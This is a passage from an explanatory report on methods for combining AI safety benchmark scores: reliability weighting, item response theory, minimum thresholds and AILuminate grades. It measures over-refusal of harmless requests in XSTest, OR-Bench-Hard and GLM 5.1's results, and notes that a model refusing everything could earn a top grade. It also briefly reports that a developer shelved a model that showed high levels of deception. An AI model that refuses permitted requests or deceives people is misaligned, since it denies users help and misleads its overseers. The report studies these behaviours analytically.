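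## Weighting by reliability and estimating a common underlying ability

Harder and larger tests cost money, and many people who build composites have to use existing scores. They can still give noisier scores less weight, or use all the tests together to estimate the trait underlying the scores.

### Shrinking noisy scores toward the mean

When a model scores unusually high on an unreliable test, part of its lead is probably luck, so the best guess at its true score lies nearer the average. Brennan and Lee (2022), in *Correcting for Bias*, set out the usual formula, which Kelley published in 1947:

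estimated true score = (1 − r) × mean + r × observed score

Here r is the test's reliability, which is one minus its noise share. In the six-model table, XSTest has a reliability of 0.54 and a mean of 0.968. The formula lowers Gemini 2.5 Pro's XSTest score from 0.99 to 0.980 and raises Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.96 to 0.964, so Gemini's lead drops from 3 points to 1.6. HarmBench has a reliability of 0.99, so its scores barely change.

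It might seem natural to shrink the scores first and then convert them to z-scores, but this has no effect. Shrinking multiplies every model's distance from the mean by r, which also multiplies the spread by r, and the two cancel:

r(x − mean) / (r × spread) = (x − mean) / spread

The reliability has to come in after standardizing:

composite = ⅕ × the sum over the tests of r_j z_j

The cancellation depends on every model having taken the same test. If some models had answered fewer prompts, their scores would be less reliable and would shrink more than the others', and standardizing would not fully undo the extra shrinkage.

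The next table applies the correct order to the scores the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025. A minus sign means Gemini leads.

| Test | Reliability | Claude's lead over Gemini in z-scores | Lead after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.99 | +1.27 | +1.26 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.71 | +1.09 | +0.77 |
| BBQ | 0.90 | +1.50 | +1.36 |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 0.90 | −1.37 | −1.23 |
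| XSTest | 0.54 | −2.47 | −1.33 |
| Mean of the five | | +0.004 | +0.16 |

Claude now scores 0.56 and Gemini 0.40, whereas both scored about 0.58 with plain z-scores. The gap widens because XSTest, where Gemini has its biggest lead, loses nearly half its weight. The ranking of all six models stays the same, but one more safe answer from Gemini on SimpleSafetyTests would no longer put it ahead of Claude.

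The new gap is still weak evidence that Claude is safer, because its standard error is about 0.15, nearly as large as the gap. The reliabilities account only for sampling noise, so they are too high if the judges make random mistakes. But they may be too low because all the models answered the same prompts. If sharing prompts halved the noise, the gap would shrink to 0.08.

In a raw average, Kelley's formula makes almost no difference to these two models. Claude leads by 5.6 points with or without it, since most of the lead comes from HarmBench.

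The formula also assumes that true scores rise in a straight line with observed ones. In *Regressed Score Estimates*, Brennan (2022) argues that this leads to inconsistencies with classical test theory, the framework that defines reliability. One problem is that true scores should have r times the variance of the observed scores, but the shrunken scores have r² times. On XSTest, the shrunken scores vary only about half as much as the true scores should. Shrunken scores can therefore be good guesses for individual models while understating how much the models differ from one another.

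Longjohn and colleagues describe a more flexible kind of shrinkage, a Bayesian hierarchical model. It treats one model's true pass rates on different tests as draws from a common distribution and pulls each observed rate toward that model's typical level, with rates from small tests moving the most. They tried it on their invented example with tests of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, where a plain average could not establish which of two models was better. The Bayesian method correctly favoured the second model, but much of that result came from the priors they chose, which assumed pass rates of about 0.50 for the first model and 0.525 for the second and counted as much as some 4,000 extra questions per test.

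This method would also slightly raise Gemini's 0.65 on HarmBench because Gemini did well on the other four tests. That is reasonable if carefulness in one area predicts carefulness in another, which is doubtful for tests chosen to cover different risks.

### A fixed reference scale

Reliability weighting still measures each test's spread across the models being compared, so adding a model changes every score. A builder can avoid this by always using the mean and standard deviation of a fixed baseline group. One possible baseline is the set of nine models that Kaiyom and colleagues chose in 2024 to compare ordinary and adversarial HarmBench prompts. On the ordinary prompts, those nine have a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.16. With this baseline, a lead of 0.06 is always worth 0.375 standard deviations, even if other models are added later.

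A fixed scale stops small differences from growing as models converge. Suppose again that five of six models pass every prompt in SimpleSafetyTests and the sixth gives one unsafe answer. Ordinary z-scores would lower the sixth model's composite by 0.54 relative to the others. The penalty would be 0.07 if the November 2025 spread of 0.027 were used as a permanent reference.

The drawback is that saturated tests again have little effect on the composite. If every model scored between 0.98 and 1.00 on HarmBench, the best and worst would be only an eighth of a baseline standard deviation apart. Dividing a test's scores by a constant is the same as choosing a new nominal weight for it, so the composite becomes a weighted average of raw scores.

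The baseline must also come from a time when the test separated models well. On XSTest, which measures needless refusals, the November 2025 models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.012. GLM 5.1 scored 0.46 in May 2026, which is 42 standard deviations below their mean. A model that complied with every request in HarmBench would be only 3.2 standard deviations below the mean on that test. A baseline taken from already bunched scores would permanently make needless refusals count far more than helping with crimes.

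Fixed endpoints avoid the need for baseline models. Longjohn and colleagues describe the version used in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks:

rescaled score = (score − low) / (high − low)

The low point can be the score from blind guessing, which is 0.33 on BBQ. If the high point is 1, each BBQ point is then worth 1.5 rescaled points. Longjohn and colleagues note that the high point can be harder to choose.

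### Item response theory

Item response theory tries to recover the underlying trait itself. Its two-parameter form gives every prompt its own logistic curve, with a difficulty b_j and a steepness a_j, known as the prompt's discrimination:

P_j(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(t − b_j)))

P_j(t) is the chance that a model with trait t passes prompt j. A computer estimates the difficulties, discriminations and traits together from the record of which models passed which prompts.

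The amount a prompt reveals about a model's trait is its Fisher information:

information = a_j² P_j(t)(1 − P_j(t))

The approximate standard error of the trait estimate is one over the square root of the total information from all the prompts. For example, an easy test and a hard one might each have 100 prompts and a discrimination of 1. If a strong model passes 99% of the easy test and 50% of the hard one, the hard test provides 25 units of information and the easy test only about one, so including the easy test reduces the standard error from 0.200 to 0.196. A model 4.6 units weaker passes 50% of the easy test and 1% of the hard one, so the easy test provides 25 units and the hard test only about one. A saturated test can therefore still help measure weak models, even though it adds almost no information about the strongest ones.

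This doesn't mean that a strong model can fail an easy prompt for free. The maximum-likelihood estimate of t is the value at which

sum of a_j x_j = sum of a_j P_j(t)

where x_j is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Failing an easy prompt reduces the left side by as much as failing a hard prompt with the same discrimination.

Under the equation, if all discriminations are equal and the table is complete, as HELM Safety's is, the model that passes the most prompts gets the highest trait estimate, so the ranking is the same as one by total passes. Each test counts in proportion to its number of prompts. With the prompt counts recorded by Stanford AIMS, BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would each get 34% of the weight, XSTest 15%, HarmBench 14% and SimpleSafetyTests 3%. The six models would keep their usual order, but nobody chose those weights based on the harms involved.

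Estimating a separate discrimination for every prompt changes the weights again, and it requires many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fitted the two-parameter form to eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. To check the estimates, it split the models in half and selected the 25 prompts with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. On HarmBench, those prompts kept only 38% of their apparent discrimination in the other half. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly, its estimated discrimination goes toward infinity, and if nearly every model passes a prompt, its estimated difficulty can also become extreme. Adding statistical assumptions that discourage extreme values raised the 38% to 76%.

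The same study used the fitted curves to shorten tests. An adaptive test gives each model the prompt that is most informative at its current trait estimate, then updates the estimate. About ten such prompts predicted full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Shorter tests save money, but one that reproduces a saturated score separates the top models no better than the full test.

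### Joining easy and hard benchmarks

The trait scale is more useful when models have taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a method for placing such models on one scale, which the research group Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index. They apply the logistic curve to whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores.

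Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose model A scores 0.73 on an easy benchmark, model C scores 0.73 on a hard one, and only model B is tested on both, scoring 0.95 on the easy one and 0.27 on the hard one. If the easy benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and both slopes to 1, A has a capability of 1 and B about 3. B's score of 0.27 puts the hard benchmark's difficulty one unit above B's capability, at about 4, so C's capability is about 5. A and C are therefore about four units apart, even though they had the same score on their respective benchmarks.

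The link is weak where scores are near the ceiling. If B had scored 0.97 on the easy benchmark, its capability would be about 3.5, and C's would rise to 5.5. Ho and colleagues have a similar problem at the floor. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks in their data, and they think the method probably overestimates how difficult those benchmarks are.

The capability scale has no natural zero or unit, because shifting or stretching all the values leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving the benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index sets its scale with two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

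Two features of the index would cause trouble in a safety score. Ho and colleagues fit it by least squares, which minimizes the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Where the curve is flat, changing C hardly changes the prediction. A two-point shortfall from an expected score of 0.99 therefore pulls a model's estimate down only one twenty-fifth as strongly as the same shortfall from 0.50, even though dropping from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the failures. *Frontier Lag* explains that the index also takes each model's best result on a benchmark across different settings. That suits a measure of what a model can do, but a safety score should probably give more weight to the worst setting.

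### Whether safety is one ability

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities, but they use one for simplicity. It predicts most benchmark scores fairly well, and on benchmarks with more than 40 results it explains 81% of the variance on average. The exceptions form a pattern. Several Claude models do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on a visual one.

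The assumption of a common underlying ability is harder to defend for safety. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* estimated a separate trait for each of its eight benchmarks, then looked for common factors among 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. The paper interprets the three as strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context, but cautions that the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

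HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which measures how often models answer harmless requests that look harmful. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused requests. A change that improves a model's score on one kind of safety test can therefore lower its score on another.

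Forcing these benchmarks onto one scale could lower a model's estimated safety when it answers a harmless question. This would happen if the common trait mainly reflected strictness, because OR-Bench-Hard's prompts would then have negative discriminations. Requiring all discriminations to be positive would prevent this, but OR-Bench-Hard's weight would then fall toward zero. The HELM Safety table partly hides the conflict between answering and refusing, because XSTest gives credit for both.

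Even HarmBench seems to measure more than one trait. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined 81 models' answers to HarmBench on HELM Safety. Three of the four prompt sets it considered that reward refusal were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. Only HarmBench, with an average pass rate of 0.67 under the paper's strict marking, varied enough to analyse.

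Stewart and colleagues fitted models to 80% of the HarmBench answers and predicted the rest. The best model with a single trait typically gave the actual outcome a probability of about 72%. A model with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text gave it about 77%, and did better in all five random splits of the data. When they removed the copyright prompts, the advantage shrank to about 76% against 75%.

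A quarter of HarmBench tests whether models reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues suggest that these results depend mostly on whether a model memorized the text in training and have little to do with its willingness to refuse. A model that refused every dangerous request but reproduced every protected text would score 0.75, while one that complied with a fifth of all requests would score 0.80. HarmBench had 82% of the composite's effective weight in November 2025, so memorization may explain some of the apparent differences in how often models refuse harmful requests.

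The evidence for several traits is fairly strong, but a summary score could still be useful. Direct and contextual requests had a correlation of 0.785, so a model that refuses one kind usually refuses the other. Stewart and colleagues accept that a score that combines different behaviours can be good enough for some purposes. But it can't support the claim that a higher-scoring model is safer in any particular respect.

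### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

Another approach is to decide which benchmarks deserve influence before combining anything. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, rated 158 benchmarks using results that developers had reported for 117 models. They score each benchmark on three qualities:

- Discrimination combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
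- Anti-saturation measures remaining headroom. Four fifths of it is one minus the average score, with capable models counting more, and one fifth is the headroom expected in 30 days if the recent trend continues.
- Impact measures how widely capable models' developers report the benchmark.

CRITIC, a weighting method that gives more weight to varied and independent criteria, assigns each quality about a third of the total. Humanity's Last Exam ranks first with 0.685, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ranks 140th with 0.220. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has little headroom and scores only 0.115 for anti-saturation, but it still ranks 16th overall because it separates models and many developers use it.

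The first part of the discrimination measure works poorly near a ceiling. Its 2% threshold is meant to filter out noise but shrinks with the range of scores. In the six-model table, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests each separate 14 of the 15 model pairs by this rule, even though many of the gaps on SimpleSafetyTests are a single point. The percentile range does distinguish the two benchmarks, at 51.5 points for HarmBench and 5.5 for SimpleSafetyTests.

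Zhu and colleagues suggest using saturated benchmarks only as basic sanity checks. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, argue for keeping them in the calculation, because a benchmark that is too easy to separate the top models may still separate models that score near zero on harder ones. Like Ho and colleagues, they fit an S-shaped curve to each benchmark and put all the models on one ability scale. Their data set, taken from developers' announcements, has 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations but only about 10% of the possible scores.

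Lin and Lin tested whether keeping more benchmarks improves rankings. They ranked the same models once using ten selected benchmarks and once using the full collection, then checked both rankings against benchmarks they had left out. Using the full collection raised the rank correlation from 0.804 to 0.839 in one group of models and from 0.765 to 0.802 in a larger one.

A bigger collection also contains more near-duplicates, which gain influence simply by being numerous. Lin and Lin therefore compare the benchmarks' written descriptions and weight each benchmark by

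weight ∝ 1 / (1 + the sum of its similarities to the other benchmarks)

This rule gives two identical benchmarks half a share each. When Lin and Lin entered existing benchmarks several times, models moved an average of 0.63 places under this rule and 1.95 places under equal weighting. The rule barely changed how well the ranking predicted other benchmarks. It can also give a subject too little weight when models report different tests, because a model that reports only one of two duplicates gets half a share for that subject. Lin and Lin correct this by calculating the weights separately for each model from the tests it reports.

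HELM Safety also has some duplication, since three of its tests mainly check whether a model refuses harmful requests. If those three had a similarity of 0.5 to one another and none to BBQ or XSTest, they would get 14% of the weight each and the other two 29% each. A model that refused everything would then score 0.56 instead of 0.69. The lower score seems like an improvement, but it depends on similarities invented for this example, and similar wording is only a rough guide to whether two tests measure the same behaviour.

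### Precision and moral importance

All these methods weight tests partly by statistical properties that don't measure harm. SimpleSafetyTests, which covers suicide and child abuse, has a reliability weight of 0.71, largely because it has only 100 prompts. With 400 similar prompts, its weight would be about 0.91, though the harms would be equally serious. Item response theory assigns zero information to a prompt that every model is certain to pass, whether it asks for a rude joke or a biological weapon.

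Pass rates leave out much of what matters morally, because pass-or-fail marking counts a mildly harmful answer and a catastrophic one as the same failure. Better statistical methods can estimate a pass rate more accurately, but they can't recover how severe the failures were.

Shrinkage also involves a moral choice. Kelley's formula raises Grok 4's SimpleSafetyTests score from 0.92 to about 0.94, treating some of its failures as bad luck. The adjusted score may be the best prediction, but a regulator who thinks it worse to approve a dangerous model than to delay a safe one has reason not to raise the lowest score.

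These methods are right to take precision into account, because a test on a serious subject can still be too noisy to be informative. If models' scores on SimpleSafetyTests differed only by chance, giving it more weight because child abuse is terrible would mostly reward luck. Haupt and colleagues' model of developers' incentives handles this better than reliability weighting alone, because it has a separate term for how much each item is worth.

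Builders can also decide first what the composite should measure and then reduce its noise. In *The Most Reliable Composite Score*, Lord and Woodbury (1955) derived formulas for dividing testing time among several tests once the composite's intended true score is fixed. For a fixed total number of prompts, a composite with weights w_j is least noisy when the number of prompts in each test is proportional to w_j s_j, where s_j is the standard deviation of the noise from a single prompt in that test.

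HELM Safety uses 2,944 prompts in total. If it kept its equal weights and applied this rule to the November 2025 scores, HarmBench would grow from 400 prompts to about 1,130 and SimpleSafetyTests from 100 to about 400, while BBQ and AnthropicRedTeam would shrink by roughly half. The noise variance of the composite would fall by about half, and the number of points on one test needed to offset a point on another would stay the same.

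## Minimum thresholds and separate reporting

Reliability weights, z-scores and the other combining methods keep a saturated test in the composite but change how much it counts. A builder can instead remove the test from the composite and use it as an entry requirement. Under such a threshold rule, a model must reach a minimum on each essential criterion, whatever its other scores.

### How a threshold rule works

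The rule has four steps:

1. Choose the essential criteria, meaning those where strength elsewhere should never make up for a failure, and set a minimum for each.
2. Test every model and check whether its results show that it meets the minimums.
3. Exclude the models that don't, or keep them on the list with a clear mark.
4. Rank the rest on criteria that still separate them, such as HarmBench or FAR.AI's estimated cost of finding a jailbreak.

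A saturated refusal test can't rank strong models, but it works well as an entry requirement because it can still expose a weak one. In the May 2026 HELM Safety results, GLM 5.1 scored 0.81 on SimpleSafetyTests and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.98. GLM still has the higher composite, by 0.81 to 0.80, because it did better on BBQ and HarmBench. A minimum of 0.90 on SimpleSafetyTests would exclude GLM. Five of the other models scored at least 0.98, and the minimum would not affect their order. If a later version of one of them scored below 0.90, it would be excluded too, however much it had improved on other tests.

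Developers also apply minimum standards when they decide whether to release a model. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception.

### What a good score proves

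To find the highest failure rate f that is compatible with a perfect score on n prompts at 95% confidence, set the chance of a perfect score to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, f is 2.95%, so a perfect score supports a minimum of 0.97 and nothing stricter. Supporting a minimum of 0.99 requires a perfect score on 299 prompts, and supporting 0.999 requires one on 2,995.

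When a model has some failures, the same reasoning gives the failure rate at which so few would occur only 5% of the time.

| Unsafe answers out of 100 | Raw score | Lower bound on the true pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.970 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.924 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.898 |

The rule should compare the minimum with this lower bound, not with the raw score. If the minimum is 0.97, a model that fails 5% of such requests has a 26% chance of passing a 100-prompt test on its raw score, but only a 0.6% chance on the lower bound.

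The stricter rule also rejects good models. A model that fails only 1% of requests would get the perfect score it needs just 37% of the time. A longer test mostly solves this problem. With 1,000 prompts, a model can give up to 20 unsafe answers and still demonstrate a pass rate above 0.97, so a model with a 1% failure rate would almost always pass.

On a short test, some models will score too close to the minimum to tell whether they meet it. The next table applies a minimum of 0.90 to the May 2026 SimpleSafetyTests scores. It counts each 0.01 below a perfect score as one unsafe answer, which is approximate because HELM's judges give partial marks. Each end of the range is a 95% confidence bound.

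| Model | Score | Range for the true pass rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Max, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.00 | Meets the minimum |
| Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.98 | 0.94 to 1.00 | Meets the minimum |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.97 | Unresolved |
| Mistral Large | 0.91 | 0.85 to 0.95 | Unresolved |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.87 | Falls short |

Testers could run more prompts on the unresolved models. If Gemini's true pass rate is 0.93, a test of about 550 prompts would have an 80% chance of showing that it meets the minimum. But testers should fix the number of attempts beforehand. With a minimum of 0.97 and 100 prompts, a model whose true pass rate is exactly at the minimum passes the test about 5% of the time on one attempt, but 22% of the time if its developer can try five fresh sets of prompts and report the best result.

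Adding essential criteria makes it more likely that a safe model will be wrongly excluded. If a safe model has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing them all. Adding criteria doesn't make it easier for an unsafe model to be accepted, because a model that is unsafe in one area must still pass the test for that area.

### The cliff at the line

With a minimum threshold, a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model is ranked. In the November 2025 table, a raw minimum of 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests would admit DeepSeek R1, which scored exactly 0.98, and exclude Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.97. Gemini, now in third place, would drop out of the ranking because of about one answer. DeepSeek would stay, although it scored lower than Gemini on HarmBench (0.47 compared with 0.65).

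Luck alone will often separate equally safe models in this way. If two models both have a true pass rate of 0.98, there is a 44% chance that only one of them will meet a raw minimum of 0.98 on 100 prompts. Applying the minimum to a confidence bound instead of the raw score doesn't solve this problem. If the bound must be at least 0.95, a model passes with one unsafe answer in 100 but fails with two, and two models with true pass rates of 0.99 would get different results about 39% of the time. On 1,000 prompts, both would pass almost every time.

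Testing with more prompts helps only when a model's score is far from the minimum threshold. For models close to it, an "unresolved" category is fairer than forcing a pass or fail. If the developers of a composite score mark models that miss the threshold instead of deleting them, readers can see how narrowly each one missed.

Developers also have no reason to improve a score that is already above the minimum, and they can let it fall. In the invented example of four developers, a minimum of 0.98 on the harm test would exclude C and D in generation 5, so C could no longer outrank the more careful B. But B's developer could still let the harm score fall from 0.993 to 0.982 in return for more helpfulness and keep first place. A minimum of 0.99 would prevent that trade, so a builder who cares about the last few failures has to set a high minimum and pay for a test long enough to show whether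 a model meets it.

### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons uses thresholds to turn AILuminate's results into grades. A system's score is the percentage of its responses that violate the benchmark's standard (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, *AILUMINATE*, 2025). Four of the five grades depend on how that percentage compares with a reference system's.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
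| Very Good | At most half the reference rate |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | From 1.5 to 3 times the reference rate |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons calls a system "accessible" if it has fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. It sets the reference rate at the worse score of the two safest accessible systems, so at least two accessible systems always get Good or better. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time and raise the standard for everyone.

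MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a rating of Good as the minimum acceptable level for a general-purpose chatbot, so the scheme comes close to a threshold rule. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the first English results for 15 systems, of which four were rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor.

The grades are easy to read, but they hide large differences between systems. The highest violation rate in the Good band is always three times the lowest. In the jailbreak results, MLCommons set the band at 7.7% to 23.1%, so a system at 23% would get the same grade as one at 8% but a different grade from one at 23.2%.

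The bands also differ between hazards. According to MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, Good runs from 5.6% to 16.7% for hate, and from 12.2% to 36.6% for chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. A system that violated the standard on 20% of the prompts in each category would be rated Good on weapons but only Fair on hate. The reference systems did worse on weapons, so the scale is more lenient there, although the possible harm is far greater.

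A weak reference can make the grades nearly meaningless. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, an anonymised Chinese-language trial, the Good band for weapons runs from 29.8% to 89.5%. The threshold for Poor, three times the reference rate, would be about 179%, so no system could be graded Poor, and one that complied with every request would be graded Fair. This was an early demonstration, but any minimum that depends on other systems' behaviour carries the same risk.

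The overall grade pools the responses for all 12 hazards, so good results on one hazard can still offset bad results on another. If each hazard has the same number of prompts, a system that gives violating answers to 90% of the weapons prompts and to no others has an overall violation rate of 7.5%. That would be Very Good under the cut-offs in the jailbreak results, and only the separate grade for weapons would show the problem.

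"Excellent" is an absolute standard, but the test can't always confirm that a system meets it. The official test has 1,000 prompts per hazard, so zero violations on a hazard shows only that the system's true violation rate for that hazard is below about 0.3%. Over all 12,000 prompts, a raw score of 0.1% allows 12 violating answers, but a system would need six or fewer to show at 95% confidence that its true rate is below 0.1%.

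Errors by the automated judge matter even more. Ghosh and colleagues consider them the largest source of error they have observed, and warn that the uncertainty in one result can span several grades. Their judge tends to flag safe answers as unsafe. Comparison with the reference partly cancels this bias, but not for the Excellent grade, which none of the 15 systems got. A judge that flagged one safe answer in 500 would rate a perfect system 0.2% unsafe.

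MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* does not measure usefulness, so MLCommons acknowledges that a model that refused everything could get the top grade. Developers can also keep their systems out of the results. The French edition names three systems whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results, including a preview of xAI's Grok 3. A threshold rule should list such systems as untested. Otherwise a developer could avoid a failing grade by withholding the model.

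### Reporting scores separately

A builder can also publish a profile with one score per criterion instead of combining the results. In the May 2026 HELM results, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same published mean, 0.87. Their profiles show that Grok scored 0.96 on XSTest and Gemini 0.75, and that Gemini's mean leaves out a BBQ score of zero.

Profiles are common outside safety testing. Arena's *Leaderboard Overview* shows each model's ranks in several categories side by side, and one version of Grok ranks between fourth and 14th depending on the category. Someone who cares mainly about one category can see whether the overall leader also ranks well there.

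If a builder does publish a ranking, rank intervals show how much of it could be luck. Longjohn and colleagues describe a way to calculate them called bootstrapping:

1. For each test, draw a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, until it is as large as the original.
2. Recalculate every model's composite and rank from its answers to those prompts.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of each model's ranks.

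The public table for November 2025 doesn't include answers to individual prompts, but the binomial formula gives a good approximation. The table below also groups the models into tiers. Two models share a tier if the gap between their composite scores is not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold because there are 15 pairs to compare.

| Model | Raw mean | 95% rank interval | Tier |
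|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 1 | A |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 2 | A |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 3 to 4 | B |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 3 to 4 | B |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | 5 | C |
| Grok 4 | 0.838 | 6 | C |

GPT-5's lead over Claude is 2.8 times its standard error. That would be significant if these were the only two models, but the correction for multiple comparisons raises the threshold to 2.9. If the shared prompts halve the noise variance, GPT-5 and Claude differ significantly, as do DeepSeek and Grok, while Gemini and Llama remain tied. With mean z-scores instead of raw means, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini would each have a rank interval of 1 to 3.

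Readers often compare models by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Longjohn and colleagues warn against this, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. If both scores have the same standard error, a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for significance, but the intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9. Longjohn and colleagues recommend a confidence interval for the difference itself. For charts, they use 83.4% intervals, which stop overlapping at about the point where the difference becomes significant.

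Reports should include a table that lists effective weights next to the nominal ones. For the May 2026 HELM results, such a table would have shown BBQ's unexpectedly large influence, which might have prompted someone to check the scoring program. The table should also give the number of models and indicate how much the weights depend on any single model. An entry requirement should have its own line because it can exclude a model even though its weight in the ranking is zero.

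### Objections

Many readers want one number or grade. AILuminate's builders designed its overall grade for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy or release a system. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, wanted "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). That aim is reasonable, and journalists given a page of scores and intervals may just calculate their own average. But a threshold rule also gives a simple answer, because a buyer can read that a model met every minimum and is in the top tier, then look at the profile if the decision is important.

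Someone also has to choose the thresholds, and as with weights, there is rarely a natural place to set them. But a minimum is easier to debate than a weight. People can argue about whether a chatbot may help with one in 100 plainly harmful requests, while few have a view on how many XSTest points should offset a HarmBench point. A builder who picks the minimum after seeing the results can still use it to remove a particular competitor. On the November 2025 scores, for example, raising a raw minimum on SimpleSafetyTests from 0.97 to 0.98 removes Gemini. Publishing the minimums before testing would prevent this.

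Tiers can hide real differences, because failing to distinguish two models doesn't show that they are equal. Gemini's lead over Llama is about one standard error, so without other evidence the odds are roughly five to one that Gemini's true composite is higher. A buyer choosing between them who cares only about this composite should choose Gemini. Tier boundaries can also be arbitrary. Suppose three models score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only gaps above 0.014 are significant. The middle model is tied with both others, but they are not tied with each other. Builders can avoid both problems by printing the scores and rank intervals in two extra columns beside the tiers.
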